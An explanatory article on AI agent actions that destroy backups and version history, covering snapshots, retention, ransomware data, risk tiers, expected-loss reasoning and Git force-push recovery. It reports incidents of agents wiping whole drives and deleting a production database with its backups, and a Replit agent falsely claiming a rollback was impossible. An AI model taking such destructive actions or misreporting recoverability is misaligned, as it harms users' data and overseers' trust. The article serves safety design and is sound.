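# AI agent actions that destroy backups, version history and other means of recovery

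## What counts as a means of recovery, and which actions destroy one?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a code repository or a cloud account. Agents make mistakes as they edit files, run programs and manage servers. People usually recover from these mistakes by using backups, old versions of documents or trash folders. But an agent with enough access to damage data often has enough access to delete those too. Some engineers and researchers therefore rank deleting a means of recovery among the riskiest things an agent can do, even when the deletion does no visible harm.

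The issue comes up in ordinary jobs like freeing disk space. MacStories' *How I Freed Up 400 GB of Storage on My Mac* describes doing this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Qoder, which sells a desktop agent, describes a similar case in its documentation. A user with 7 GB free on a Mac asked the agent to scan the disk, list what it could clear and wait for confirmation. The agent found 23 GB of cached files from a programming tool, 18 GB of Docker images (packaged software environments), 12 GB of app caches and 31 GB of local snapshots made by Time Machine, Apple's backup program. The cleanup freed about 84 GB, the sum of all four items, so it apparently deleted the snapshots too.

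Programs can usually rebuild a cache or download an image again. A snapshot is a saved copy of the disk at an earlier moment, from which the user could have recovered a lost file. The harm in this case was probably small. The Eclectic Light Company's *Beware the full startup disk* (2025) says that Time Machine normally deletes such snapshots after 24 hours and that a user can safely remove all but the latest. It also warns that deleting one cannot be undone.

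Each step an agent takes is a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "delete this disk". The software around the model can carry out the request, refuse it, or show a person an approval prompt and wait. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. A risk tier is a level assigned to an action in advance that determines how the software handles it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five tiers, ranging from actions with no effect, which an agent may take alone, to irreversible actions, which it may never take on its own authority. The right tier for deleting 31 GB of snapshots depends on what else the user could have restored from.

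### The layers of recovery

A means of recovery is anything that lets someone restore an earlier state, including the settings and keys that a copy depends on. Most systems have several, some stored close to the data and others far from it.

Undo and the trash folder are the means of recovery closest to the user. Undo typically lasts as long as the program stays open. A trash folder uses soft delete, which hides data but keeps it restorable for a set period. In Gmail that period is 30 days, according to Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services. When a user empties the trash, Google applies a second soft delete, which hides the items from the user but lets authorised administrators restore them. The usual delays are 15, 30, 45 or 60 days, and Google sees little reason to go beyond 60, because by then people have noticed most hijacked accounts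 and data problems. Such a delay is a retention period, which is how long a system keeps a backup, an old version or a deleted item before permanently removing it.

Files that agents delete often never reach the trash, because delete commands typed at a command line generally bypass it. In *Agent wiped D*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes an agent that removed folders across a whole drive, none of which appeared in the Recycle Bin. *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, describes an agent that ran a delete command on an entire drive while clearing a project's cache. According to the user, recovery largely failed.

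Version history, the record of earlier states that a document editor or code repository keeps, is another means of recovery. Google found it useful against corrupted data but not against most deletions, because some implementations discard an item's earlier states when someone deletes the item.

Snapshots cover more, often a whole disk or database. They are quick to make and restore, largely because they sit in the same storage as the original, but this also means that a failed disk destroys both. On a Mac, snapshots can also be lost when space runs short. The Eclectic Light Company's *Aren’t snapshots purgeable?* (2026) shows how Time Machine's snapshots turn used space into "purgeable" space, which macOS may reclaim by itself.

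A backup is a copy kept for restoring data after a loss. Backups further removed from the live data tend to be more out of date. In Google's illustration, a database change reaches a second live copy within seconds, an export to a file takes 40 minutes, and a full backup of the underlying file system takes hours. Restoring from the export could therefore lose the last 40 minutes of work.

The furthest means of recovery are copies held at another site, in another account or on another medium. A copy is independent if it survives the deletion of the original and nobody can delete it with the same credentials. A tape in a warehouse meets both conditions. A snapshot on the same disk usually meets neither, and a backup in the same cloud account may survive the loss of the original but still be something the same agent can delete with one command.

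### Why services stack them, and why a replica is not a backup

Google combines these layers because no single one protects against every kind of data loss. Its engineers count six root causes, from user error to the destruction of a site. Each can cause widespread or narrow losses, suddenly or gradually, which makes 24 combinations. A trash folder, for example, is the main defence against a user's mistake, but it doesn't protect against a data centre fire.

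Replication keeps a second live copy in step with the first, which protects against a broken machine or a lost site. Google's engineers call it a "classic but flawed response" to the question of whether a backup exists, because a mistaken deletion is also copied to every replica, probably before anyone can step in. Microsoft gives the same warning about attacks that encrypt data in near real time, and suggests keeping a further backup that nobody can alter, separate from the others.

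Two data losses at Google show that recovery can depend on tape, and even on copies held on users' devices. In February 2011 Gmail lost a significant amount of user data, more than its internal safeguards could restore, and engineers recovered over 99% of it from tape. In March 2012 engineers discovered that a program written to remove tracks that Google Music users had deleted had also removed about 600,000 audio references it should have kept. The faulty program had first run a month earlier. Tapes held 436,223 of the tracks, and restoring them took just under a week and required trucking in thousands of tapes. The other 161,000 or so had been lost before they could be backed up. Most of those were store-bought or promotional tracks, which Google replaced from the store's copies. For the rest, Google had to request new uploads from users' devices.

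### Recovery-destroying actions

A recovery-destroying action removes, disables or shortens the life of a means of recovery. Security specialists have catalogued such actions for years because victims of ransomware (software that encrypts data until the victim pays) are more likely to pay when they have nothing to restore from. MITRE's *Inhibit System Recovery*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers deleting recovery data and turning off recovery services. In the cloud, it also covers disabling versioning and backup policies, and deleting snapshots, machine images and earlier versions of files.

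Guidance for defenders includes some of the same actions and adds others. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), asks that backups resist editing and overwriting as well as deletion. NCSC guidance reprinted in Westcoast Cloud's *Ransomware Resistant Cloud Backup Datasheet* (2025) lists changes that should trigger an alert, including mass deletion requests, backups stopping, altered retention periods and changed encryption policies. Encryption matters because an encrypted backup can't be restored without its key, and *New guidance on ransomware-resistant backups* lists key management among the NCSC's main recommendations.

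An agent can take any of these actions in good faith, with no attacker involved, while trying to save money or tidy an account.

| Form | Example | When the way back disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the copy | An agent short of disk space deletes old snapshots | At once, unless soft delete delays it |
| Overwriting the copy | A script saves today's damaged database over the only good backup | At once |
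| Shortening its retention period | An agent changes "keep for 30 days" to one day | When the system next clears out expired copies |
| Switching off future copies | An agent turns off versioning on a storage folder to cut costs | From the next change to the data; existing copies stay |
| Deleting the key that decrypts it | An agent removes an encryption key that looks unused | When the key is gone, though the backups still appear in every list |
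| Deleting an original whose backups go with it | An agent deletes a storage volume that holds its own backups | At the same moment as the data |

A Git force-push, which makes a shared branch of code point to a different history, is closest to overwriting. The last row describes what happened to PocketOS, which makes rental-management software. Its founder, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that an agent deleted the production database and "all volume-level backups" in a single call.

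Unlike the other actions, switching off future copies destroys nothing that already exists, and anyone with access can switch them back on. The damage is limited to whatever someone changes or deletes while copying is off. Shortening a retention period is similar until the system deletes something under the new limit.

### How they differ from ordinary destruction

If an agent drops a database table, deleting all its rows, the action is destructive and quite possibly expensive, but people will notice quickly and can restore the table if last night's backup is sound. If the agent deletes only the backup, nobody notices because every query still works.

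*POLAR* (2026), a paper on blocking risky tool calls, uses a definition from automated planning in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state that held before it. Dropping the table is reversible while the backup exists, because loading the backup restores the table. Deleting the backup makes dropping the table irreversible. So a recovery-destroying action can be recognised because it makes other, previously reversible actions irreversible.

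The two categories overlap. Deleting the PocketOS volume destroyed both the data and its backups. Deleting a project folder that uses Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can do the same. Git keeps the project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, so one command deletes the files and their past versions, and both are lost unless another copy exists. The Eclectic Light Company notes that clearing old backups from a full backup disk also risks losing copies of old documents. If the user has since deleted a document from the computer, the backup holds the only copy left, so deleting the backup loses the document.

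An agent that deletes a file from the command line skips the trash, so it fails to use an available means of recovery but does not destroy one. It does destroy one if it empties a trash folder that already holds files.

Deleting a file can do harm even when a good backup exists. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone restores a file after a colleague has continued editing it. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's later edits in every test. A merge that compared three versions of the text kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph. When both changes touched the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

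### Irreversible for whom?

Whether an action can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it, what access they have, and how much time has passed. In a service built the way Google describes, a user who empties the trash can no longer recover the files, but a support engineer with the right tool can restore them until the soft-delete period ends. Backups can have a similar grace period. Microsoft's Azure Backup keeps a deleted backup for an extra 14 days, so a company can recover the backup if it notices the mistake in the first week, but not if it notices in the fourth.

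Waghmare and Sufi's definition depends on what the "acting principal", the actor whose authority is under assessment, can restore with the access it already has. They set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the principal must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Deleting a snapshot can break the first condition, and removing an administrator's access can break the second even if every copy is intact. The third concerns disclosure, which a backup can't undo. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, includes this last distinction in its tiers, ranking effects that the system can fully restore as safer than those where it can restore only the agent's own state, "though the world may already have seen the effect".

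Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the cost of reversing it. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that have to change course midway, counts an action as irreversible when compensating for it is impossible "or its cost is prohibitive". By that standard, the Google Music deletion was reversible for Google, which had the tapes, the trucks and a team that had rehearsed a large restore weeks before, but a small company with the same tapes might have had to abandon the recovery.

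An agent's own statement about whether data can be recovered is poor evidence. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of an investor, Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

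## Why would deleting a backup be worse than deleting the data it copies?

Suppose a company has a customer database and one good backup. Deleting the database takes the service down until someone restores it from the backup, while deleting the backup does no visible harm. A tiering scheme that scores actions by immediate damage will therefore rank deleting the database high and deleting the backup low.

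One argument that deleting the backup is worse is that people and agents will keep making mistakes. If one of them wipes the database by mistake, it can be restored from the backup, but without the backup the whole database is lost. The harm of deleting the backup therefore depends on what anyone does to the database before a new backup exists.

### The added expected loss

Let p be the chance that any one later operation destroys the data, and n the number of operations before a new backup exists. Let L be the permanent loss if the data goes and r the cost of restoring it. If mistakes are independent of each other, all n operations go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That disaster costs r with the backup and L without it. Deleting the backup adds the difference:

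added expected loss = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) × (L − r)

As an illustration, suppose each operation has a 0.1% chance of destroying the database (p = 0.001), 500 operations will run before the next backup (n = 500), losing the data permanently costs $1,000,000 (L), and restoring it from a backup costs $5,000 (r). Deleting the database while the backup exists costs $5,000. If the backup is deleted instead, there is a 39.4% chance that a later operation destroys the database, and the missing backup then adds $995,000 to the loss. The expected cost of deleting the backup is therefore about $392,000, or 78 times the cost of deleting the database, even though there is a 61% chance that it costs nothing. With the other values unchanged, deleting the backup has the higher expected cost if at least six operations will run before the next backup.

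The least reliable input is p, the chance of disaster per operation, which is a guess. If p is one in 10,000, the figure drops to about $48,500. Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that has just deleted a backup it mistook for clutter may misjudge the data too, so p could be unusually high right after the deletion.

### When the figure shrinks

| Change to the example | Added expected loss |
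|---|---|
| None: one good backup, 500 operations until the next | about $392,000 |
| A new backup exists after 10 operations | about $9,900 |
| A second copy works 95% of the time | about $19,600 |
| Both of these | about $500 |
| The backup is stale, and redoing the missing work would cost $400,000 | about $234,000 |
| The backup would not have restored anything | nothing |

If there is a second copy, deleting the first matters only in the 5% of cases where the second fails, so the expected loss is one-twentieth as large. This assumes that the second copy survives whatever destroyed the first. If the same credentials can delete both copies, one cleanup may remove both. At PocketOS, a single call deleted the database and its volume-level backups.

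Owners often don't know how good their backups are. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* reports a 2026 survey by Veeam, a backup company, in which nine in ten security leaders believed they could recover quickly from an attack. Only 28% restored all their data, and the average organisation recovered 72% of its affected data. Attackers may have damaged some of those backups, so the figures probably understate how well an untouched backup works.

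The gap until the next backup depends on what the agent did. If it deleted last night's copy and the schedule still runs, the gap ends tonight. If it also switched off the schedule, the gap keeps growing until somebody notices.

A new backup doesn't fully replace an old one, though. The formula covers only future damage, but old backups also protect against past damage that no one has noticed yet. By the time Google's engineers discovered the faulty Google Music deletions, a new backup would have copied a library with the tracks already missing.

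With a second copy and a short gap, deleting an old snapshot to save $2,000 in storage is a sensible trade against a $500 risk. In the base case it is a terrible trade, even though the command could be identical.

### Ratings that become false

Dropping a table is reversible only while a backup exists. If an agent deletes that backup, a scheme that rates "drop table" as recoverable becomes wrong, even though nobody has edited the scheme. The next drop then runs with the light checks meant for reversible mistakes. The same applies to every other action whose rating relied on that backup, such as a bulk update or a faulty migration to a new database layout.

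Waghmare and Sufi's five-tier system includes a partial safeguard. An operator can move an action to a safer tier if a saved copy exists, but must declare what the copy contains, how to restore it and how long it will last. The software must confirm the copy before each call. If it can't, the action goes back to its stricter tier.

This check helps only if the agent purges the backup before dropping the table. The check then finds no copy, so the drop gets the stricter tier. If the agent drops the table first, the check finds the backup, and the software rates the drop as recoverable and lets it proceed. The purge then removes the last copy. No check on the drop could have prevented this, because the drop was still recoverable when the software rated it.

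Whether an agent drops the table or purges the backup first, both end up gone, but the order affects people's chances to step in. After a drop, queries start failing and somebody may restore the table before the purge. If the purge comes first, the first visible symptom is the drop, when it is too late to restore anything. Stopping the purge prevents the permanent loss in either order, which is a good practical reason for a scheme to treat it separately. When the drop has already happened, the purge adds a loss of the full $995,000 instead of $392,000, because the mistake is now certain.

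To apply any of this, a scheme needs information about which backups exist, and public descriptions of agents rarely cover recovery. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Forty of them clearly showed how agents use tools, and two clearly showed a recovery mechanism. Developers may have recovery mechanisms that they don't describe.

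### Option value

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, but with land instead of data. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year analysed irreversible decisions whose future benefits are uncertain. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the idea as a two-period model. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which fixes its use permanently, or preserve it and choose again later, after learning what each use is worth.

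Say that in the second period development will be worth 110, and preserved land will be worth either 200 or 0 with equal chances. A planner who goes by averages compares 110 with 100 and expects 110 from developing. A planner who waits will get 200 half the time and 110 the other half, an average of 155. The difference, 45, is the option value. In general it is

E(max(P, D)) − max(E(P), E(D))

where P and D are the second-period values of preserving and developing, and E is the average over what might happen. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk. A large enough gain from developing now can still outweigh it.

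Deleting a backup, like developing the land, brings a small gain now but gives up a choice that may matter later. The owner frees some storage but can no longer restore the data from that copy. This helps explain why a backup can be worth paying for even if nobody ever uses it.

Option value in Fisher's sense, however, is only a small part of what a backup is worth. It measures the gain from choosing after learning what happened, compared with fixing the best choice in advance. An owner who committed in advance to restoring the database after 500 operations, damaged or not, would waste $5,000 in the 61% of cases where nothing went wrong, or about $3,000 on average, ignoring any newer work that the restore would overwrite. That $3,000 is the option value, and the rest of the backup's $392,000 value is ordinary insurance.

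The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis adds that the theory requires an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Keeping a backup therefore gains nothing if the owner doesn't discover the damage before the backup expires.

### Relative reachability

Machine-learning researchers have tried to make agents avoid irreversible changes in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward when an action makes other states of the world harder to reach.

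They define R(x; y) as how reachable state y is from state x. In the simplest version this is the probability of ever getting from x to y under the best possible course of action. They then compare the current state c with a baseline b, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step. The penalty is the average, over all states y, of

max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0)

multiplied by a constant that sets how much side effects count against the task.

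A simpler penalty that only measured whether the agent can get back to the baseline would be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The program could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route that left the box movable. Neither push was exactly reversible, so the simpler penalty was at its maximum for both, and the program pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it learned to take the safer route.

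Data and its backup have four possible states, since each can be present or absent. As long as one copy exists, a competent operator can reach all four, because either copy can be recreated from the other. With neither copy, only the empty state is reachable. The measure therefore gives the first deletion a penalty of 0 and the second a penalty of 3/4, regardless of which copy the agent deletes first. If the agent purges the backup and then drops the table, it is penalized only for the drop.

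Relative reachability does not support treating the deletion of a duplicate backup as worse than the deletion of the data. R assumes the "best possible course of action" after the deletion, so it leaves out later mistakes, which are the main reason to keep a duplicate. But if the backup holds an older version that the live database no longer contains, deleting it makes that version unreachable, and the penalty is positive immediately.

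The method handles delayed harm well. Krakovna and colleagues run both the current state and the baseline forward with the agent idle, so if the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks several steps later, the penalty covers it. Cutting a retention period does the same kind of delayed harm.

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, so it is feasible only in very small environments. It also counts all states equally, so losing a scratch file could count as much as losing payroll records. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, possibly with weights learned from human feedback.

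### Learning to reset

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) to do a task and a second to return everything to its starting position. Before each action, the software checks the second policy's estimate of how well it could restore the starting position, which in the simplest setup is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate is too low, the software cancels the action and the second policy takes over.

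In a small grid world, requiring a value of 0.4 instead of 0 cut the number of manual resets by 78%. A simulated robot pushing a puck eventually earned the same reward as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets.

Such a check would block the agent from dropping the database once the backup is gone, because the reset policy would have nothing to restore from. But it might well allow the agent to delete the backup first. If "starting position" means only that the live data is intact, the system is still in its starting position after the backup is deleted. To block that deletion, the designer would have to include the backup in the definition.

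A bigger obstacle is that, as Eysenbach and colleagues note, the policy cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Learning this way is fine in a simulator but unacceptable on a company's only database. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach.

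### What ransomware victims report

Ransomware attackers try to remove backups on purpose, which makes their victims a rough test of what losing one costs. The most direct comparison comes from a survey of 2,974 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered an attack in the previous year. The research agency Vanson Bourne ran it in early 2024 for the security company Sophos. According to Security Boulevard's *Sophos* (2024), 94% of respondents said that the attackers had tried to compromise their backups. TechRadar's *Ransomware attackers are increasingly targeting backups* gives further results:

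| | Backups compromised | Backups intact |
|---|---|---|
| Median ransom demand | about $2.3 million | about $1 million |
| Share that paid | 67% | 36% |
| Median payment | $2 million | $1.062 million |

Sophos found that attackers succeeded in 57% of their attempts to compromise backups. It reported that overall recovery costs were eight times as high for victims whose backups were compromised as for other victims.

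These gaps probably overstate the value of the backups themselves. Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) found that organisations with compromised backups were also 63% more likely to have their data encrypted. Losing a backup doesn't cause encryption, so it is more likely that stronger attackers or weaker defences led to both. The following year's survey, covered in ITPro's *Ransomware victims are getting better at haggling with hackers*, provides some more direct evidence. Of the victims who paid, 28% paid more than the first demand, and a lack of backups was among the causes.

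Vanson Bourne also ran the survey for the newest edition, Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), with 2,158 respondents in 17 countries, according to Sophos' *79 percent ransomware attacks originate from compromised identities* (2026). Among organisations whose data attackers had encrypted, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. The median payment fell from $1 million to $769,000.

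The change was sharper in Britain. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) reports that the use of backups rose from 39% to 78% in a year, while the share paying the ransom fell from 54% to 18%. This fits the argument, though both trends could have a common cause, such as better overall security.

The worldwide percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 14% of these victims both used backups and paid the ransom. The survey doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that attackers often steal data before encrypting it, and a backup doesn't stop them from publishing it.

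### Leaks and payments

The expected-loss argument supports judging a backup deletion by the loss it makes possible, but it doesn't show that the deletion is worse than a leak or a mistaken payment. Waghmare and Sufi give their highest rating to deliberately sending content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, and they don't lower that rating when a saved copy exists. A saved copy of a file can't justify a lower rating for a payment either.

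Paying thieves to delete stolen data doesn't reliably work. After police disrupted the LockBit ransomware gang in 2024, investigators learned that it had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, even though victims kept paying, according to a report by the incident-response firm Coveware, published by Veeam.

In the example above, sending $1 million to the wrong account with no chance of a refund costs $1 million at once. Deleting the only backup costs $392,000 on average, and deleting one of two copies shortly before the next backup costs $500. If every backup deletion ranked above every leak, deleting a spare snapshot would count as more serious than emailing the whole customer database to a stranger.

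## Does a Git force-push destroy work for good?

A force-push usually doesn't destroy work for good, or at least not right away. It points a shared Git branch at a different history, so the branch no longer leads to the dropped work. That work typically stays in storage for weeks, and colleagues often have copies. Some less notorious Git commands can lose more work.

### Commits, branches, remotes and clones

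A commit is a saved version of a whole project, with a message, an author and a link to the commit before it. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string of letters and digits that it computes from the commit's contents, including that link. Commits can't be edited in place, so changing an old one creates a new commit with a new hash, and every later commit then needs a new hash too.

A branch is a name, such as "main", that points to one commit. Git shows the branch's history by following the links backwards from that commit. When someone adds a commit to the branch, Git moves the name to the new commit.

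A clone is a copy of the repository with its history, usually on a programmer's own machine. A remote is another copy that the clone exchanges commits with, often on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. Pushing sends commits to the remote and updates the remote's branch to match the clone's. Fetching copies the remote's new commits into the clone without changing the files the programmer is working on.

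### From A-B-C to A-D

Suppose the main branch on the server holds commits A, B and C, in that order, and a developer called Maya wrote B and C. An agent cloned the repository when the branch held only A. The agent adds a commit, D, on top of A and tries to push. Git rejects the push because D doesn't build on C, so pointing the branch at D would remove B and C from it.

The normal remedy is to fetch Maya's commits and combine them with D. If the agent adds the `--force` option instead, the server moves "main" from C to D, and the branch becomes A-D. B and C are still in the server's storage, but they are now "unreachable", meaning that no branch or other name leads to them. Anyone who makes a new clone sees A-D, with no sign of B or C.

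Maya's files don't change. The next time she fetches, Git reports a forced update. Her branch has diverged from the server's, which is missing B and C and has one commit she doesn't have. If she merges the two branches and pushes, B and C return to the server. If she runs `git pull --rebase`, which replays unpublished commits on top of the server's version, Git can drop B and C from her branch too, because she had already published them.

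Even then, the reference log, or reflog, in her clone still lists C. The reflog is a private record of where each branch name has pointed. Any other clone that had fetched C also lists it in its reflog.

The agent's clone never fetched C, so it has no copy, but the output of the force-push contains C's hash. jvt.me's *How to Undo a git push --force* (2021) shows an example line of this output, with the old hash on the left and the new hash on the right. If nobody saved the output, C's hash is also in the remote branch's reflog in any clone that had fetched C.

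Someone who has a copy of commit C and knows its hash can point a new branch at it and merge that branch into "main". Or they can force-push "main" back to C, which removes D from "main". A rule against all force-pushes would also block that quick repair.

Recovery is harder when the author's clone is gone, because pushing and cloning don't copy reflogs. If B and C had come from another agent on a temporary cloud machine that shut down after the push, the server might hold the only copy.

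### How long Git keeps unreachable commits

As long as a branch in Maya's clone leads to C, Git keeps it indefinitely. If she moves her branch to match the server's, the reflog takes over. The manual for Git's cleanup command, `git gc`, gives these defaults:

| What Git keeps | Default period |
|---|---|
| Reflog entries for commits still in the branch's history | 90 days |
| Reflog entries for commits no longer in it, such as C | 30 days |
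| Unreachable commits that no reflog lists | 2 weeks |

Git counts the two weeks from the stored object's modification time, so they don't necessarily add to the 30 days. If C is already more than two weeks old when its reflog entry expires, the cleanup that expires the entry may also remove C.

Unreachable commits may outlast these periods because cleanup doesn't run on a fixed schedule. Git starts it automatically when a repository has about 6,700 loose objects (pieces of data stored as separate files) or more than 50 packs (bundles of them), so a clone with little activity may keep C for much longer. According to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), the `git maintenance run` command now defaults to a method that condenses a repository without a full cleanup, so unreachable commits tend to stay longer.

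But anyone with access to the clone can set the periods to "now". One command then empties the reflog, and another immediately deletes every unreachable commit.

### What GitHub and GitLab keep

Git doesn't keep a reflog by default in the kind of repository that servers use, so recovery there depends on the hosting service.

GitHub's instructions for removing leaked passwords and other secrets, *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, warn that commits may still be accessible after a force-push in clones and forks (copies under other accounts), through pull requests that refer to them, and in cached pages that anyone with the commit's hash can open. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub cached views the hidden danger* explains that GitHub stores a repository and its forks together, so a commit dropped from one remains visible from all of them.

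To purge a commit from GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, an administrator has to clear the affected pull requests, run a cleanup on the server and remove the cached pages. The cleanup won't purge the commit if any reference to it remains. This makes it harder to remove a password, but it is lucky for Maya. The instructions include no promise to keep dropped commits for any particular time, so this persistence isn't a substitute for a backup.

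According to GitLab's *Housekeeping*, its routine cleanup removes unreachable objects after a two-week grace period. A project administrator can also trigger pruning manually, which cuts the period to 30 minutes. An agent with administrator access could therefore force-push a branch and remove the dropped commits within an hour.

Some commits survive even this. When a project has forks, GitLab may keep shared data in a common pool, and it never deletes unreachable objects from that pool. GitLab also creates hidden "keep-around" references to some commits, and its *Stop creating keep-around refs* notes that users can't remove them. Few users would know in advance whether their lost commit has one.

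### Forcing with a lease

Git has a safer version of the force-push, `--force-with-lease`. It replaces the remote branch only if that branch still points to the commit the clone last recorded for it. In the example, the agent's clone last recorded "main" at A, but the branch is at C on the server, so Git rejects the push.

An agent can defeat this check without meaning to. If it responds to the rejection by fetching and trying again, the fetch updates its clone's record of the remote branch to include C. The second push then succeeds and drops B and C, even though the agent never combined them with its own work. The manual for Git's push command describes the same weakness and says the protection is "trivially defeated" when an editor fetches in the background.

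Adding `--force-if-includes` closes most of this gap. Git then also checks the local branch's reflog to see whether the branch ever included the remote's latest commit. The agent's branch never included C, so Git rejects the push even after a fetch. Adam (2023), in *Git*, recommends always using the two options together. `--force-if-includes` does nothing on its own, and it doesn't block the push if the agent included C at some point and then discarded it.

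Plain `--force` turns off all these checks. It also applies to every branch in the push, so with some settings it can overwrite branches that the agent wasn't working on.

### Git commands ranked by what they leave recoverable

This ranking runs from the most recoverable to the least. It assumes default settings and no other backup of the folder.

| Action | What it removes | Where the work survives |
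|---|---|---|
| Hard reset (`git reset --hard`) with everything committed | Commits from a local branch | The clone's reflog, normally for at least 30 days |
| Force-push with both lease options | Commits that the pusher's branch once included | The pusher's reflog, other clones, the host |
| Plain force-push | Any commits on the remote branch | Other clones and the host, but perhaps not the pusher's clone |
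| Deleting a remote branch | The name and the history that only it led to | The same places, but the hash is harder to find |
| Rewriting the whole history and force-pushing it | The old version of every affected commit | Old clones, forks and the host, until someone cleans them |
| Dropping a stash | One set of shelved changes | An unnamed commit in one clone, until cleanup |
| Expiring the reflog and pruning at once | All unreachable commits in that clone | Other clones or the host, if anyone pushed the commits |
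| Hard reset with uncommitted edits | Edits since the last commit | Nowhere, except for contents already staged with `git add` |
| Cleaning untracked files (`git clean`) | Files that nobody has added to Git | Nowhere in Git |

A deleted remote branch is harder to recover than a force-pushed one because the command's output doesn't include the old hash, and Git also deletes the clone's log for that remote branch. A dropped stash is hard to recover because it normally exists in only one clone. Git stores a stash as a commit, but dropping it removes the log entry that pointed to that commit.

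Pruning's rating is the most debatable. Pruning a clone loses nothing if the server has every commit that matters, but if someone has just reset a week of unpushed work by mistake, it makes the loss permanent. Pruning also changes the ratings of other commands, as deleting a database backup does. A hard reset is easy to undo while the reflog exists, but after an immediate prune the clone no longer has the commits to restore.

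The bottom two rows deserve more attention than they usually get. Maya's commits had already existed in at least two places, her clone and the server, when someone force-pushed over them, but an uncommitted edit exists only in the file itself. An agent that runs a hard reset to get a clean start can erase an afternoon of a user's work, and the reflog won't help because the work was never committed. Staging a file does save its contents, so a determined user may find them among Git's unnamed objects until Git cleans those up.

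`git clean` can be even worse, because with the option that includes ignored files, it deletes files the user has deliberately kept out of Git. GitHub recommends putting files likely to contain sensitive data on the ignore list, so these files may well include the only copy of a local password file. Committing work before discarding it would make most of these losses easier to recover, moving them from the bottom of the table to the top.

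### Legitimate reasons to rewrite history

Developers routinely force-push after rebasing their own branches. Suppose a developer pushes a branch and later wants it to build on the latest version of "main". Rebasing reapplies the branch's commits on top of that version, creating new commits with new hashes. The server still has the old commits, so it rejects an ordinary push and the developer has to force it. If nobody else has added to the branch, the force-push drops only the old versions of the rebased commits from the branch.

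Some security settings also lead to a force-push. If a branch requires signed commits and a collaborator has pushed an unsigned one, GitHub's *About protected branches* tells them to rebase to add the signature, then force-push the result.

Removing a leaked password from Git history is the harder case, because the purpose is to make an old version unrecoverable. GitHub advises revoking the password first, after which rewriting history may be unnecessary. An agent that goes straight to rewriting history skips this safer and more urgent step.

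If a rewrite is still necessary, the user runs git-filter-repo, which rebuilds every commit from the leak onwards. The user can still discard the rewritten clone and start again at this stage. The user then force-pushes all branches and tags with the `--mirror` option, and GitHub describes the rewrite as irreversible after this push. The option also deletes any branches on the server that are missing from the local clone, so pushing from an incomplete clone can remove unrelated work.

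The cleanup removes signatures from commits, breaks comparisons in old pull requests, and may cause colleagues to lose work that they pushed during it. A colleague with an old clone can also bring the password back by pulling and pushing as usual.

### What branch protection covers

Hosting services can block force-pushes on chosen branches. On GitHub, an administrator creates a rule for a branch name or pattern, and by default the rule blocks force-pushes and deletion. GitLab protects a project's default branch automatically, according to GitLab's *Protected branches*. In the A-B-C example, either protection would have made the server reject the force-push, whatever options the agent used, provided the agent had ordinary permissions.

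Administrators are the main gap in branch protection. GitHub exempts them by default, so an agent that uses an administrator's credentials can force-push to a protected branch unless someone has turned the exemption off. On GitLab, users with the Maintainer role can normally remove the protection. They can also delete a protected branch through the website or the API (the interface that programs use), though not through Git itself. An agent with a Maintainer's API token could therefore delete the branch even if its Git commands were restricted.

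Branch protection can cover less than it appears to. On GitHub's free plan, it is available only for public repositories. If several GitLab rules match a branch, the most permissive one usually applies. Teams often leave their working branches unprotected so that people can rebase them, and those branches may contain unmerged work.

Protection on the server doesn't stop an agent from resetting the branch, cleaning untracked files, dropping a stash or pruning the reflog inside a clone.

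### Nuisance or recovery-destroying?

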